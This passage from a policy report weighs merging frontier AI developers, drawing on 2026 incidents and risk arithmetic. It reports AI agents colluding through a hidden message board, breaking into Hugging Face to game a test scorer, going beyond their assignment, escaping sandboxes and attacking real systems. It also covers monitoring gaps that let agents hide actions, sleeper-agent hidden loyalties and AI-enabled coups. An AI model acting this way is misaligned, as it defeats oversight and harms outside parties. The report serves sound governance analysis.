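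The Commerce Department acted after researchers at Amazon used Fable to obtain information about carrying out a cyberattack, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no details of the concern. It described the flaws the model had found as minor and already known, and said other companies' models could find them too. Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in playing down the finding, but it also said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided it used a transparent and fair process set out in law.

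The government had no such process. *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) argues that it used export controls because they were the most powerful tool available at short notice, and that it hardly considered the effect on allied countries, which also lost access. The order was much broader than a concern about one weakness required, but it also stopped something that the developer would not stop by itself. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Anthropic had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily.

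On June 26, the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos for a limited group, which Bove puts at over 100 American companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on June 30, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable returned the next day with extra filters on cybersecurity questions. Anthropic agreed to let federal authorities test future frontier models before release. Its rivals kept selling their models, though OpenAI had to show the government its GPT-5.6 family before releasing it widely in July. The order covered access to the two models and did not require anyone to stop training.

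The developers' own halts began that summer, after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately suspended frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that reached the internet, then decided case by case which work could resume. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until August 28. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the company restarted this run once new safety and security requirements were in place, but was still holding back some smaller experiments.

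OpenAI also delayed parts of the development and release of its next model, Astra, while it strengthened protections against cyber misuse and unauthorized actions by the model. On September 1 it judged these safeguards good enough for release. It planned to make Astra available soon, but to limit the most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a group of testers at first.

OpenAI had stopped only the runs that it considered most dangerous, and plenty of other work continued. Fortune (2026) reports that the number of experiments per OpenAI researcher reached its highest recorded level in mid-August.

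Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's pause with Anthropic's recent statement that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report. Less than two weeks later, Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that Anthropic had stopped some work too. After three incidents it disclosed in July, Anthropic had suspended outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, had paused the riskier environments in which it trained them. Most of this training had resumed by September 1. Both companies may therefore have had training on hold while the press was describing a disagreement about whether to pause.

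In September, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and the company paused training again. Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) dates the decision to September 25, hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites. But The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that training and internal use of its frontier models resumed on October 1, 11 days after the pause began. That would mean the pause began on about September 20 and the public probably learned of it five days later.

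OpenAI used the pause to have teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and restarted, and announced the restart three weeks later, on October 23, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

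The day before that announcement, the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research had described weaknesses they found in OpenAI's systems earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but neither evaluator had verified this. OpenAI had decided for itself when to stop, what to repair and when the repairs were good enough.

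| Halt in 2026 | Who decided | How fast | What stopped | What rivals did | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | US Commerce Department | Anthropic complied the same evening | Access to both models | Kept selling their own models | Controls ended after 18 days, with new filters |
| OpenAI, summer | OpenAI | Immediately for some risky work | Some training and tool use, and parts of Astra's development and release | Anthropic paused some training, but said its best models needed no pause | Largest run restarted August 28, and OpenAI judged Astra ready for release by September 1 |
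| Anthropic, summer | Anthropic | After incidents disclosed in July | Outside cyber tests and riskier training | OpenAI paused some training | Most training had resumed by September 1 |
| OpenAI, September | OpenAI | About five days before the public knew | Training and internal use of frontier models | No leading rival appears to have joined | Restart on October 1 |

### What a merger would change at each step

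In 2026, the weakest step in stopping an emergency was noticing the problem. Fortune (2026) reports that before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents had cooperated for months by leaving notes on a message board that employees didn't know existed. A merged project with the same monitoring would presumably have missed the notes too.

A merger would let one safety team see every frontier model and apply a single set of warning thresholds. But people outside the developer noticed several of the year's problems. Amazon's researchers found the weakness in Fable, and METR and Redwood found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring. Having two developers to compare also helped. Fortune (2026) notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic pointed to their reinforcement learning environments as a source of the trouble. When two companies have the same problem, the cause is more likely to be the method they share than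 one team's carelessness. A single project could still invite outside evaluators and set up rival teams to check each other, but no competitor or customer could force it to.

Merging frontier developers into a single project is most useful in an emergency when all the leading models share the same danger. Suppose that any developer, including a merged project, has a 60% chance of stopping in response to a certain warning. If the danger is in one developer's system, only that developer has to stop, and the chance is 60% with or without a merger. But if every frontier model shares the danger, five developers deciding independently would all stop only 8% of the time (0.6⁵), while a single project would still stop 60% of the time. A government with legal power over all five could also stop them with one order, without a merger. If a single project ignored the warning, as it would 40% of the time,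 all frontier development would continue, whereas at least one of five independent developers would almost certainly stop and perhaps alert the rest.

Carrying out the stop is mostly an engineering problem, and a company can solve it about as well as a state. Under the rules OpenAI introduced in August, its monitoring system should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. If the activity looks like a serious security breach, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and if they cannot, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as running the models being watched. A monopoly might find that expense easier to bear, since no competitor could undercut it by spending less. But even a perfect off switch stops only the computers connected to it, so if a model had already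 copied its weights to a rented server, the copy would keep running after the project turned off all its data centers.

A merger could help most with keeping a halt in force. Suppose one company leads its nearest rival by a month and stops for six months. The rival catches up after one month and carries on, so the halt delays the frontier by only that month. A merged national project with a nine-month lead over China could stop for six months and delay the frontier by the full six months. If it stopped for a year, the delay would be only nine months, unless China had also agreed to stop.

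OpenAI's statements suggest that it was paying close attention to competitors. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, speaks of urgency and of preparing for "the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI" in Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that when OpenAI first paused parts of its work on Astra, it made clear that it would eventually release the model.

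A longer halt could be very valuable if it came at the right time. MacAskill wants the project to pause once AI systems can do AI research, because it could then put large numbers of them to work on safety. If they made safety research ten times faster, a three-month pause would produce as much research as two and a half years of work beforehand. He thinks systems around the human level could do this even if they were not perfectly aligned, because people could control them or pay them. This is the best argument for centralizing as a protection against sudden loss of control, but it relies on the kind of system that might cause the emergency. If the monitors could not tell honest safety research from sabotage, the extra work might do more harm than good.

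### Whether a project would use its power to stop

The Manhattan Project had no competitor inside the United States, and the president could have stopped it at any time. The government had started the project largely because it feared that Germany would make an atomic bomb first. By late 1944, Allied investigators in Europe had found that Germany was far from having one, and in May 1945 Germany surrendered. The project did not slow down after the surrender. It tested its first bomb ten weeks later, and in August the United States dropped two on Japan.

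The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project at the end of 1944 because the German threat had disappeared, and he is the only scientist known to have resigned for that reason. Others stayed and objected. In June 1945, a group in Chicago wrote the Franck Report, which argued against using the bomb on Japan without warning, and in July Leo Szilard organized a petition to President Truman that seems never to have reached him. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that a panel of four physicists advised the government's committee on the bomb, but they were not full members and the committee did not have to follow their advice. She proposes a board with legal authority to avoid that weakness.

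By then the project had other purposes. The bomb might end the war with Japan, and some officials also hoped it would give them leverage over the Soviet Union. Similarly, if China dropped out, the leaders of an AI project founded to beat it could find other reasons to continue, such as curing diseases, paying back investors or keeping a military advantage.

But the comparison is imperfect. Germany's defeat removed only one reason to hurry, because the United States was still fighting Japan. The defeat was also not a warning about the bomb itself. The leaders who continued the bomb project were endangering other people, but leaders of an AI project who ignored signs of a loss of control would also be endangering themselves, which should make them more willing to stop.

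A closer parallel is from 1942, when physicists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Hans Bethe soon calculated that it would not, others checked again, and the work continued. The physicists could settle the question with known physics, but an AI project's board would have to decide without a comparable calculation. The Manhattan Project is therefore good evidence that a project may not slow down when its rival disappears, but weak evidence of what a project would do after a real alarm.

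The politics of 2026 are a more direct guide, though an equally imperfect one. When OpenAI paused in September, President Trump told reporters that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes", because it was far ahead of China. Yet in June his administration had shut off Anthropic's Fable in an evening. Ownership partly explains the difference. In June the government was regulating another organization's product, and Anthropic and its customers bore most of the burden. If the government owned the project, it would be in the position NASA was in before the Challenger disaster. A halt would use up its own money, delay its own flagship, and force officials to admit their own failure.

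Competition may even have encouraged some of the halts. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing for expected public share offerings, and an AI developer that has just broken into another company has to reassure its investors and customers, who could take their money to a competitor. A state monopoly would have less to fear from them, so its staff would need another reason to report bad news, such as the whistleblower protection in Hastings-Woodhouse's plan.

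However, the companies' halts also show why race pressure matters. OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It accepted a delay of weeks, but a year's delay would be much harder for a company to accept while its competitors kept working. A monopoly could accept a delay that long without losing its position. Whether it would depends on who had the authority to stop the work, and a board that could say no to the president seems more likely to use that authority than a director who reports to him.

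### Restraint when no alarm sounds

All of these protocols need a trigger, such as a model that copies itself, a failed test or a suspicious message between agents. Gradual loss of control may never produce one. In the hypothetical bank that slowly hands its loan decisions to AI, a technician would never have reason to stop a training run, because every system works as intended and capability thresholds don't measure how many people have forgotten how to judge a loan.

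Halting training would not help that bank much either, because the AI systems already in use would stay in place. Shutting those systems off would affect the bank, but the more it depends on them, the more harm this would do. Let *C* be the harm a shutdown would cause and *D* the harm it would prevent if the danger were real. A shutdown is worthwhile when the probability of danger is above *C*/*D*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *D* is 100. In the first year, when the loan officers can still take over again, *C* might be 1, so any chance of danger above 1% would justify a shutdown. By the tenth year, with hardly any loan officers left, *C* might be 20. The threshold would then be 20%, and the project might ignore a warning that would have stopped it in the first year.

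Fable's suspension was at the less disruptive end of this range. People had been using the model for only three days, and Anthropic's other models and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were still available. If a single project supplied the whole country and had to withdraw its main model, users would have no other frontier developer to turn to. The project could reduce the disruption by keeping an older, well-understood model ready, much as Anthropic now passes some blocked Fable requests to Claude Opus 4.8. But if the danger came from something the models had in common, the project might have to withdraw the older one too.

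So gradual loss of control calls for restraint even when nothing has gone wrong. Under one part of Hastings-Woodhouse's protocol, a model could not gain access to more systems, data or computing power until its developers had made a safety case and the board had approved it by a supermajority. But the board would consider one extension at a time, so it might approve a series of individually reasonable extensions that were unreasonable in total. The board would also have authority over only the project's own use of AI, not the bank's.

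A project that controlled deployment could also make permissions expire. The bank's license to let AI decide large loans might lapse every two years unless its staff could still do the work, which the bank could prove by running for a week without the system. The State Department already holds drills to check that it can deliver an urgent CRITIC message in under ten minutes. A drill at the bank would test whether staff could take decisions back from the AI, an ability that a gradual loss of control destroys, and it would keep *C* low in case of a real emergency. A banking regulator could impose the same drill on a bank that had a choice of five AI suppliers.

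## How one project can become a single point of failure

Merging frontier AI developers would leave fewer organizations that could make a disastrous mistake, but also fewer that could catch one. A single point of failure is a part of a system whose failure brings down the whole system because nothing else can take over or correct it. Whether a merged project would be one depends on what separate developers could have done about its mistakes.

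### Weakest-link risks and repairable risks

In a weakest-link risk, one developer's failure is a disaster for everyone, however careful the others are. A repairable risk leads to disaster only if every developer fails, because any developer that hasn't failed can detect and fix another's failure.

Suppose that five developers each have an independent 10% chance of failing, and that a merged project would be exactly as careful as each of them. (These numbers are invented.) For a weakest-link risk, one failure is enough to cause disaster, so the chance of disaster is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, and merging would cut it to 10%. For a repairable risk, disaster happens only if all five fail, and the chance of that is 0.1⁵, or 0.001%. Merging would raise it to 10%, because nobody would be left to make the repair.

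The 0.001% figure depends heavily on the developers failing independently. In a common-cause failure, several supposedly separate safeguards fail together for the same reason. If half of each developer's risk came from a shared cause, such as a hidden flaw in a training method they all use, the repairable risk would rise to about 5%, because that cause would make all five fail at once. Adding a sixth or a tenth developer would not reduce it. The weakest-link risk would fall to 27.5%, because more of the failures would happen at the same time.

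| Share of each developer's risk that comes from a shared cause | Weakest-link risk with five developers | Repairable risk with five developers | Either risk with one project |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 0.001% | 10% |
| One tenth | 38.5% | 1% | 10% |
| Half | 27.5% | 5% | 10% |
| All | 10% | 10% | 10% |

If half the risk comes from shared causes, a merger removes 17.5 percentage points of weakest-link risk and adds 5 points of repairable risk. Someone unsure which kind of danger to expect should then favor the merger if the chance of the weakest-link kind is above 22%. With no shared causes the threshold is 24%, so shared causes make the decision matter less but barely change the threshold.

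The quality of the project matters far more. If bureaucracy or overconfidence doubled its chance of failing to 20%, the threshold would rise from 22% to 67%. If the project were slightly more than twice as careful as each company, it would do better on both kinds of risk and so count as a hedge. If the developers were fully independent, it would have to be 10,000 times as careful. The case for centralizing as a hedge is therefore stronger if today's developers are likely to fail together.

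### Which dangers others could repair

Sudden loss of control looks like a weakest-link risk. If a system escapes from one laboratory, copies itself abroad and resists shutdown, four careful laboratories elsewhere cannot undo the escape.

Much of gradual loss of control looks repairable when there is more than one AI supplier. Suppose the AI at the hypothetical bank starts refusing sound loans to people who change jobs often. Banks with a different supplier would still approve these applicants, a regulator could notice the difference, and the first bank could switch suppliers. If every bank used the same model, the regulator would have no other model's decisions to compare.

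Both matches are imperfect. Other developers can sometimes help contain a sudden failure, for example by using their own AI to find the escaped copies or fix the software flaws they exploit. Small failures can often be repaired without that help. OpenAI (2026) describes a test by Britain's AI Security Institute in July, in which models from OpenAI and another developer went beyond the simulated networks they were supposed to attack. The institute noticed unusual data transfers three days after the test began and contained the activity within about an hour. Loss of control in the strict sense used by Stix and colleagues is permanent by definition, so the weakest-link arithmetic applies best to the most severe failures.

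Relying on one supplier can also cause a sudden failure, because a fault in the only available model would simultaneously affect every bank, hospital and power company using it.

Gradual erosion is not repairable when its cause is something other than a faulty model. Competition between banks would weaken their loan officers' skills even if all five AI suppliers were sound. Erosion can also become a weakest-link risk if one careless developer wins customers by removing human checks and the others follow. Having several developers therefore helps most with errors in the AI itself, and much less with the pressure to hand decisions over to it.

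### How often different models make the same mistake

Separate companies can correct one another only if their systems have different faults. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models' faults differ by counting how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions both had answered wrongly. Counting only these questions avoids mistaking accuracy for similarity, since two good models will agree on most questions because both are right.

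One dataset covered 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both answered incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with the one-third expected by chance. The other dataset covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options. There, models that were both wrong agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

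Models from the same company agreed more often, but only by about 2 percentage points on the set of 71 models. Accuracy mattered more, and the more accurate models shared more of their errors even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer almost every time they were both wrong, although the two have no publicly stated connection.

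Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms chose independently, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview (0.75²⁰), but in the simulation about 20% got none. Every firm was hiring for the same job, and some of these applicants may have been poor candidates for it, so the gap isn't due to shared error alone. But an applicant whom one model wrongly rejects would be less likely to get a different result at another firm than the number of firms suggests.

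Shared errors also weaken the checks that one AI system can make on another. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity as the agreement between two models beyond what their accuracy would produce by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

For example, two independent models that each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly would agree 82% of the time, because both would be right on 81% of the questions and both wrong on 1%. If they actually agreed 91% of the time, their similarity would be (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.5. Independent models score 0 and identical ones score 1. The full measure also accounts for which wrong answers each model gives and the probability it assigns to each answer.

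Researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy, then compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Models in the more capable groups made more similar mistakes. In another experiment, nine models graded the answers of 39 models without an answer key, and every grader gave higher marks to models that resembled it, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. One large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the test. A developer that asked a competitor's model to check its own might therefore get too lenient a verdict.

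A newer test, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), found that models which answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. The vote included weaker models, which partly explains its low score. Still, the result shows that the figure of 0.001% for repairable risks optimistically assumes that it is enough for one of five developers to be right. One is not enough if the other four agree with one another and nobody can tell who is mistaken.

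These experiments used exam questions and résumés, and Goel and colleagues acknowledge that multiple-choice tests leave out most everyday use. None of the three studies measured whether models from different companies would resist oversight in the same way, and a 60% agreement rate does not mean 60% of the risk is shared. The studies make it implausible that different companies' models are fully independent. But a single project whose customers all used one model would have no variety, so the existing companies still offer some protection that a merger would remove.

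### One evaluator and four developers

Developers can also fail together because they use the same contractor. The Israeli startup Irregular tests models for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta before release. In one of its cybersecurity tests, the model had to obtain data from a fictional company whose name happened to match a real internet address. The test environment was also connected to the internet when it shouldn't have been. In a few runs, models left the simulation and broke into real systems that they mistook for part of the exercise.

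All four developers had incidents of this kind. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular told them in late July but that they informed the public separately, with Google last, in September. Google's incidents dated from May and involved three companies' systems. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* reports that Google hadn't thought them worth disclosing because they caused no harm. Constantin points out that the apparent losses of control at four developers were largely one problem at one supplier.

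Google says that Gemini stopped in all three cases after recognizing that it had entered real systems. TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing* says this sets it apart from the incidents at other developers. But models from four companies had all attacked the same real site, which Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says was so poorly secured that most frontier models could easily exploit it.

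A shared evaluator can also find rare problems that would be hard to find in one developer's results. Irregular puts the incidents at fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. At a rate of exactly 1 in 10,000, a developer with 3,000 runs would have a 26% chance of seeing at least one case, while an evaluator with 12,000 runs from four developers would have a 70% chance. A merged project could pool its results in the same way. But pooling helps only if someone checks the results, and Google didn't learn until late July about an incident that happened in May.

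Having several customers may also have helped Irregular fix the problem. It disabled the test and reviewed its records after working on the issue with one customer, so the other three benefited from that customer's involvement. A single project could get some of this protection by hiring several evaluators who use different tests. Four companies that share one evaluator have less protection than four that use separate evaluators.

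When developers work separately, one company's mistake can also make it easier for another company's model to go out of bounds, as one would expect in a weakest-link risk. During the British institute's test, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol used an access credential that another company's agent had left in public view.

### When hundreds of copies fail together

A developer may run thousands of agents at once, but copies of the same model do not provide thousands of independent judgments. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the clearest example so far. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to communicate during a cybersecurity test. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

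The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. Many had tasks that an error in the test had made impossible to complete honestly. The agents divided up the work, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. METR also found that agents joined even though they recognized that the attack was outside their assignment.

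Most of these agents ran on the same model. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a summary for Redwood Research, Greenblatt (2026) identifies an unreleased internal OpenAI model as the main one involved and estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for about 5% of the activity. The agents therefore shared most of their training. They also faced the same test conditions and, in many cases, had the same reason to cheat.

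Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of 700 agents had a 1% chance of refusing to join an attack and warning the staff. The chance of at least one warning would be 99.9% if they decided independently, but only 1% if they all reasoned identically. The real agents were somewhere in between. A passage from the *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, quoted online by a reader, describes an agent that judged the activity malicious and stayed out of it. That agent's refusal did not stop the others.

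Any company that relies on one model already has this problem, but a merger could remove the most obvious remedy, which is to have a different developer's model monitor the agents. Even the outside investigators relied on AI to read the enormous transcripts, and OpenAI gave them unusually high usage limits for this, so its own models probably did some of the reading. A project could separately train a second model as a monitor, but it would have to keep paying for a model that was worse at everything else. Goel and colleagues' findings also suggest that the second model would become a weaker check as it grew more capable and more like the first.

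### Theft and sabotage

Protecting model weights is a weakest-link problem when several developers have equally dangerous models, because a thief needs to copy only one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that four companies each have a 5% chance of having their weights stolen in a given year and a fifth, with poor security, has a 30% chance. If the thefts are independent, the chance of at least one is 43%. Bringing the fifth company up to the others' standard would reduce it to 23%, and a single project at that standard would have a 5% chance.

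A single project would probably face more determined thieves, though. In their note for Forethought, Hadshar and Davidson expect it to attract more serious attacks, and earlier, when its defenses might not be ready. They accept that it would have fewer security systems that could fail, perhaps fewer models to protect, more money to spend and better access to government security. But a very large project could be more exposed than the companies it replaced. If three companies with 100 employees each became a project with 1,000, a foreign intelligence service would have more than three times as many people to bribe or deceive.

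Hadshar and Davidson conclude that it is "not clear" whether a merger would make theft less likely. They think the US government could instead provide strong security for several companies, or require it of them. A company that had to meet a strict security standard before it could sell frontier AI would have a very large financial incentive to meet it.

Critics answer that several projects would be only as secure as the weakest one, and that more people would know secrets they could leak. This is a good argument against letting each company choose its own security standard, but a less persuasive one against a common standard that inspectors enforce. It also depends on the worst-defended company having something worth stealing. If that company's best model is a year behind the leader's, stealing it would do much less damage than stealing the leader's.

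Hadshar and Davidson also think a merger is more likely to prevent dangerous AI from spreading widely than to stop China from stealing it. Better security would stop many criminal groups and smaller states, but China has great resources and would have an even stronger motive to steal if all of its rival's work were in one project. A merger might therefore limit the number of people who could cause a disaster while doing little to protect the American lead that is supposed to buy time for safety.

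Sabotage works the opposite way from theft. If an attacker destroyed the data center of one of five companies, the other four could continue their work, including safety research and any defense against escaped AI. If an attacker disabled the only project, that work would stop. Spreading the project over several sites would reduce the danger but give guards more places to protect. MacAskill's plan to split the encrypted weights among the founding countries would make theft harder, but the project would still have to combine enough pieces to run the model, and someone could attack it then.

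A corrupted model would be harder to recover from than a destroyed data center. Suppose an insider secretly altered the project's training data so that its models overlooked certain security flaws. Copies at every site would inherit the fault, and so would any backup made after the alteration. Another developer's model might find the flaws if it did not share their blind spot.

### The argument that restriction makes society brittle

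In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor criticize "nonproliferation", their term for policies that limit how many organizations can obtain powerful AI. Allowing only one project is an extreme version of such a policy.

They argue that when many products rely on the same model, an attacker who finds a weakness in it can exploit them all. Their example is the wave of computer worms in the 2000s that spread through machines running Microsoft Windows. They also expect that restricting powerful AI to a few trusted organizations would leave society badly prepared for shocks. A government that relies on this restriction as its main defense may neglect the defenses it would need if someone leaked the weights, if methods for keeping AI under control failed, or if an adversary built its own powerful AI. And if only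 a few companies build the best models, only their researchers have the deep access that safety research needs.

Narayanan and Kapoor favor resilience, which means preparing society to limit and recover from harm wherever it starts. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they point out that people made computers safer without restricting access to them, by paying researchers to report flaws, testing software automatically and repairing it faster. They would now help schools, hospitals and power grid operators use AI to find weaknesses in their own systems, and would screen orders for synthetic biological material more carefully. These measures protect people however many developers build frontier AI.

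In the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI may justify extraordinary restrictions because it develops dangerous abilities that even its makers do not foresee. They answer that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones, so restrictions gain little time. A discovery that made training much cheaper could end the protection restrictions provide, and the damage would be greater if governments had neglected resilience in the meantime.

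The claim that restriction cannot confine powerful AI to a few organizations is in some tension with the claim that it would leave society dependent on them. If capabilities spread within months, the project would not remain the only supplier for long. Both claims can be true if they apply at different times. Everyone might depend on the project for a while, and then the restriction might fail when nobody had prepared for it.

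The most important reply comes from Narayanan and Kapoor themselves, who group resilience measures into four categories. They expect three to help whatever happens with AI, which makes them hedges in this report's terms. These three include measures such as early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers. The fourth category, which includes promoting competition, releasing open models and having several regulators, is a bet. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend it cautiously, because its measures would help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligent system harder to control.

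How good that bet is depends on how dangerous AI will become. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that Narayanan and Kapoor understate AI's impact despite saying they don't. If one escaped system could overwhelm every defense, better-protected hospitals would not save anyone, and reducing the number of places from which it could escape would be worth a good deal of brittleness. If the likely harms are cyberattacks, biased decisions and faulty products, which people can fix, the same restriction would remove some of the means of fixing them.

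Under the plan for a single pre-training project, customers could still choose among several suppliers, but all of those suppliers would have built on the same model. In the data on 349 models, Kim and colleagues found that models with the same basic architecture shared more of their errors, whichever company had made them. A flaw from the original training could survive in every product, so a bank that changed its supplier might still get the same wrong answer.

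## Concentration of power in a single project

Even if a single project kept its AI systems under perfect control, the public might have no control over the project. Power concentration means that a small group gains so much control over AI that courts, voters, rivals or other states can no longer check the group. The group could still correct its AI systems or switch them off, which nobody can do in a loss of control to AI, but no one outside the group could force it to.

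If the few people who control the project came to rule everyone else, the philosopher Philip Pettit would call everyone else unfree, even if those few ruled well. On his account, a person is unfree if someone else could interfere in her life at will, whether or not they ever do. A more practical worry is that leaders who no longer need anyone's approval hear less criticism, so they have less reason to behave well and are slower to notice their own mistakes.

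### A ruler who may not be in charge

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how one person or a small group could use advanced AI to seize power over a country. In an online discussion of the report, a commenter describes a case that is hard to classify, in which a human leader takes power with the help of AI systems and believes he commands them. The systems are almost certain to end up in control, but they keep him in office for now because a human ruler is convenient in international politics.

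One way to classify the case is to say that a person has taken over if the systems would obey an order that ended their own power, such as an order to shut down, and that AI has taken over if they wouldn't. But the leader has little reason to give that order, since he would lose his army and civil service along with the systems. He might never learn whether they would obey, and other people would see a dictatorship in either case.

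### How a merger would concentrate power

In their note for Forethought, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson give three ways in which merging western developers would concentrate power.

The project would have no Western competitors. It would gain their resources and no longer face the rivals best placed to expose its misconduct. If a company secretly trained its model to favor friendly politicians, a rival's engineers could test the model and would have a commercial reason to publish what they found. Competition also pushes companies to guarantee that their AI serves its users instead of its developer.

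A monopoly could keep its best AI system for itself, leaving everyone else with weaker ones. Hadshar and Davidson expect future AI to let people improve their lives on an unprecedented scale, so people without it would have little power compared with those who had it.

The project would also be closer to the executive branch, because the White House can be more involved in each project when there are fewer of them. Anthropic's stand against the Pentagon in 2026 over surveillance and autonomous weapons made their disagreement public, though it did not keep AI from the military. The director of a government project would be less likely to take such a stand, and even if they did, secrecy laws might prevent the public from hearing about it.

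Katzke and Futerman point out that the usual argument for a national project implies a greater danger of concentrated power. If superintelligence would let the United States overpower China's armed forces, it would also give whoever controlled it a decisive advantage over the rest of the United States. A race would require the project to work quickly and in secret, which leaves little opportunity for democratic oversight.

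Hadshar and Davidson's best guess is that centralization is "probably net bad" because of concentrated power. They hold this view loosely and are more confident that nobody can be sure either way: "If you are very confident that centralizing would be good — you shouldn't be." They also think that how well centralized or decentralized development is carried out matters more than the number of projects, so a well-designed monopoly could be better than a badly regulated industry.

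Their guess depends partly on how likely AI is to escape human control. Both put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, which they note is lower than many people's estimates. They have not modeled the trade-off. Someone who put the chance of catastrophe at 50% could accept everything they say about power and still favor a merger.

### What safeguards would have to prevent

According to *AI-Enabled Coups*, heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects are the people most likely to use AI to stage a coup. The report describes three developments that would help them.

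An AI workforce that obeys a single person could replace the soldiers and officials who might refuse an order. A plotter would not need to control the whole army, since a few battalions have sometimes been enough when they could keep other forces from intervening. Safeguards would therefore have to keep any one person from commanding the AI systems that do an institution's work, especially in the armed forces.

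An AI system might also have a hidden loyalty, appearing to serve the public while secretly advancing one person's interests. A project head who had replaced the staff with obedient AI could order it to build this loyalty into the next generation of systems. Those systems would pass the loyalty on to their successors, eventually including ones used by the army. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models that conceal their real goals until they have a chance to act on them. Safeguards would have to stop insiders from tampering with training and detect hidden loyalties before any important institution adopted the system.

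The last is exclusive access to AI that is better than human experts at strategy, persuasion, cyberattacks or weapons design. A few people with a large enough lead could prepare a coup without recruiting anyone who might report them. Safeguards would have to ensure that other people could use comparable systems, or at least see how this group was using its own.

The report illustrates all three with a story about a merger. In 2030, the US government centralizes frontier AI in Project Prometheus, led by Dr. Nathan Reeves. He gradually replaces his researchers with AI that answers only to him. He fears that the Pentagon will misuse his technology, so he has the AI make all future systems secretly loyal to him. Outside testers find nothing because no other organization's AI is nearly as capable. When the president escalates a foreign conflict, Reeves orders combat robots to surround the White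 House. He begins by distrusting other people's use of AI, and each of his steps could seem responsible to him.

Power could also become concentrated without a coup. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes how a government might come to depend on a company's AI for critical operations, which would give the company power over the state even if it hadn't sought it. The same could happen with a government project if ministers could no longer check its advice.

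### The first AGI project as a world government

MacAskill, who drew up the plan for an "Intelsat for AGI", argues in Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) that the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice. His argument assumes that people can align AGI:

1. The project has to decide what rules its AGI will follow and who settles doubtful cases. The obvious choice is the project's own governing board.
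2. If a large enough intelligence explosion follows, AGI soon leads to superintelligence, and the project gets far ahead of everyone else.
3. The project could then automate nearly the whole economy, quickly build an army, disarm other countries without bloodshed and prevent anyone else from developing superintelligence.
4. It could give power back to other governments, but only if it chose to.

MacAskill calls the third step speculative. It depends on how fast AI improves, how long the improvement lasts and whether the project needs outsiders to achieve it. If progress hit bottlenecks, competitors could catch up and existing governments could cope.

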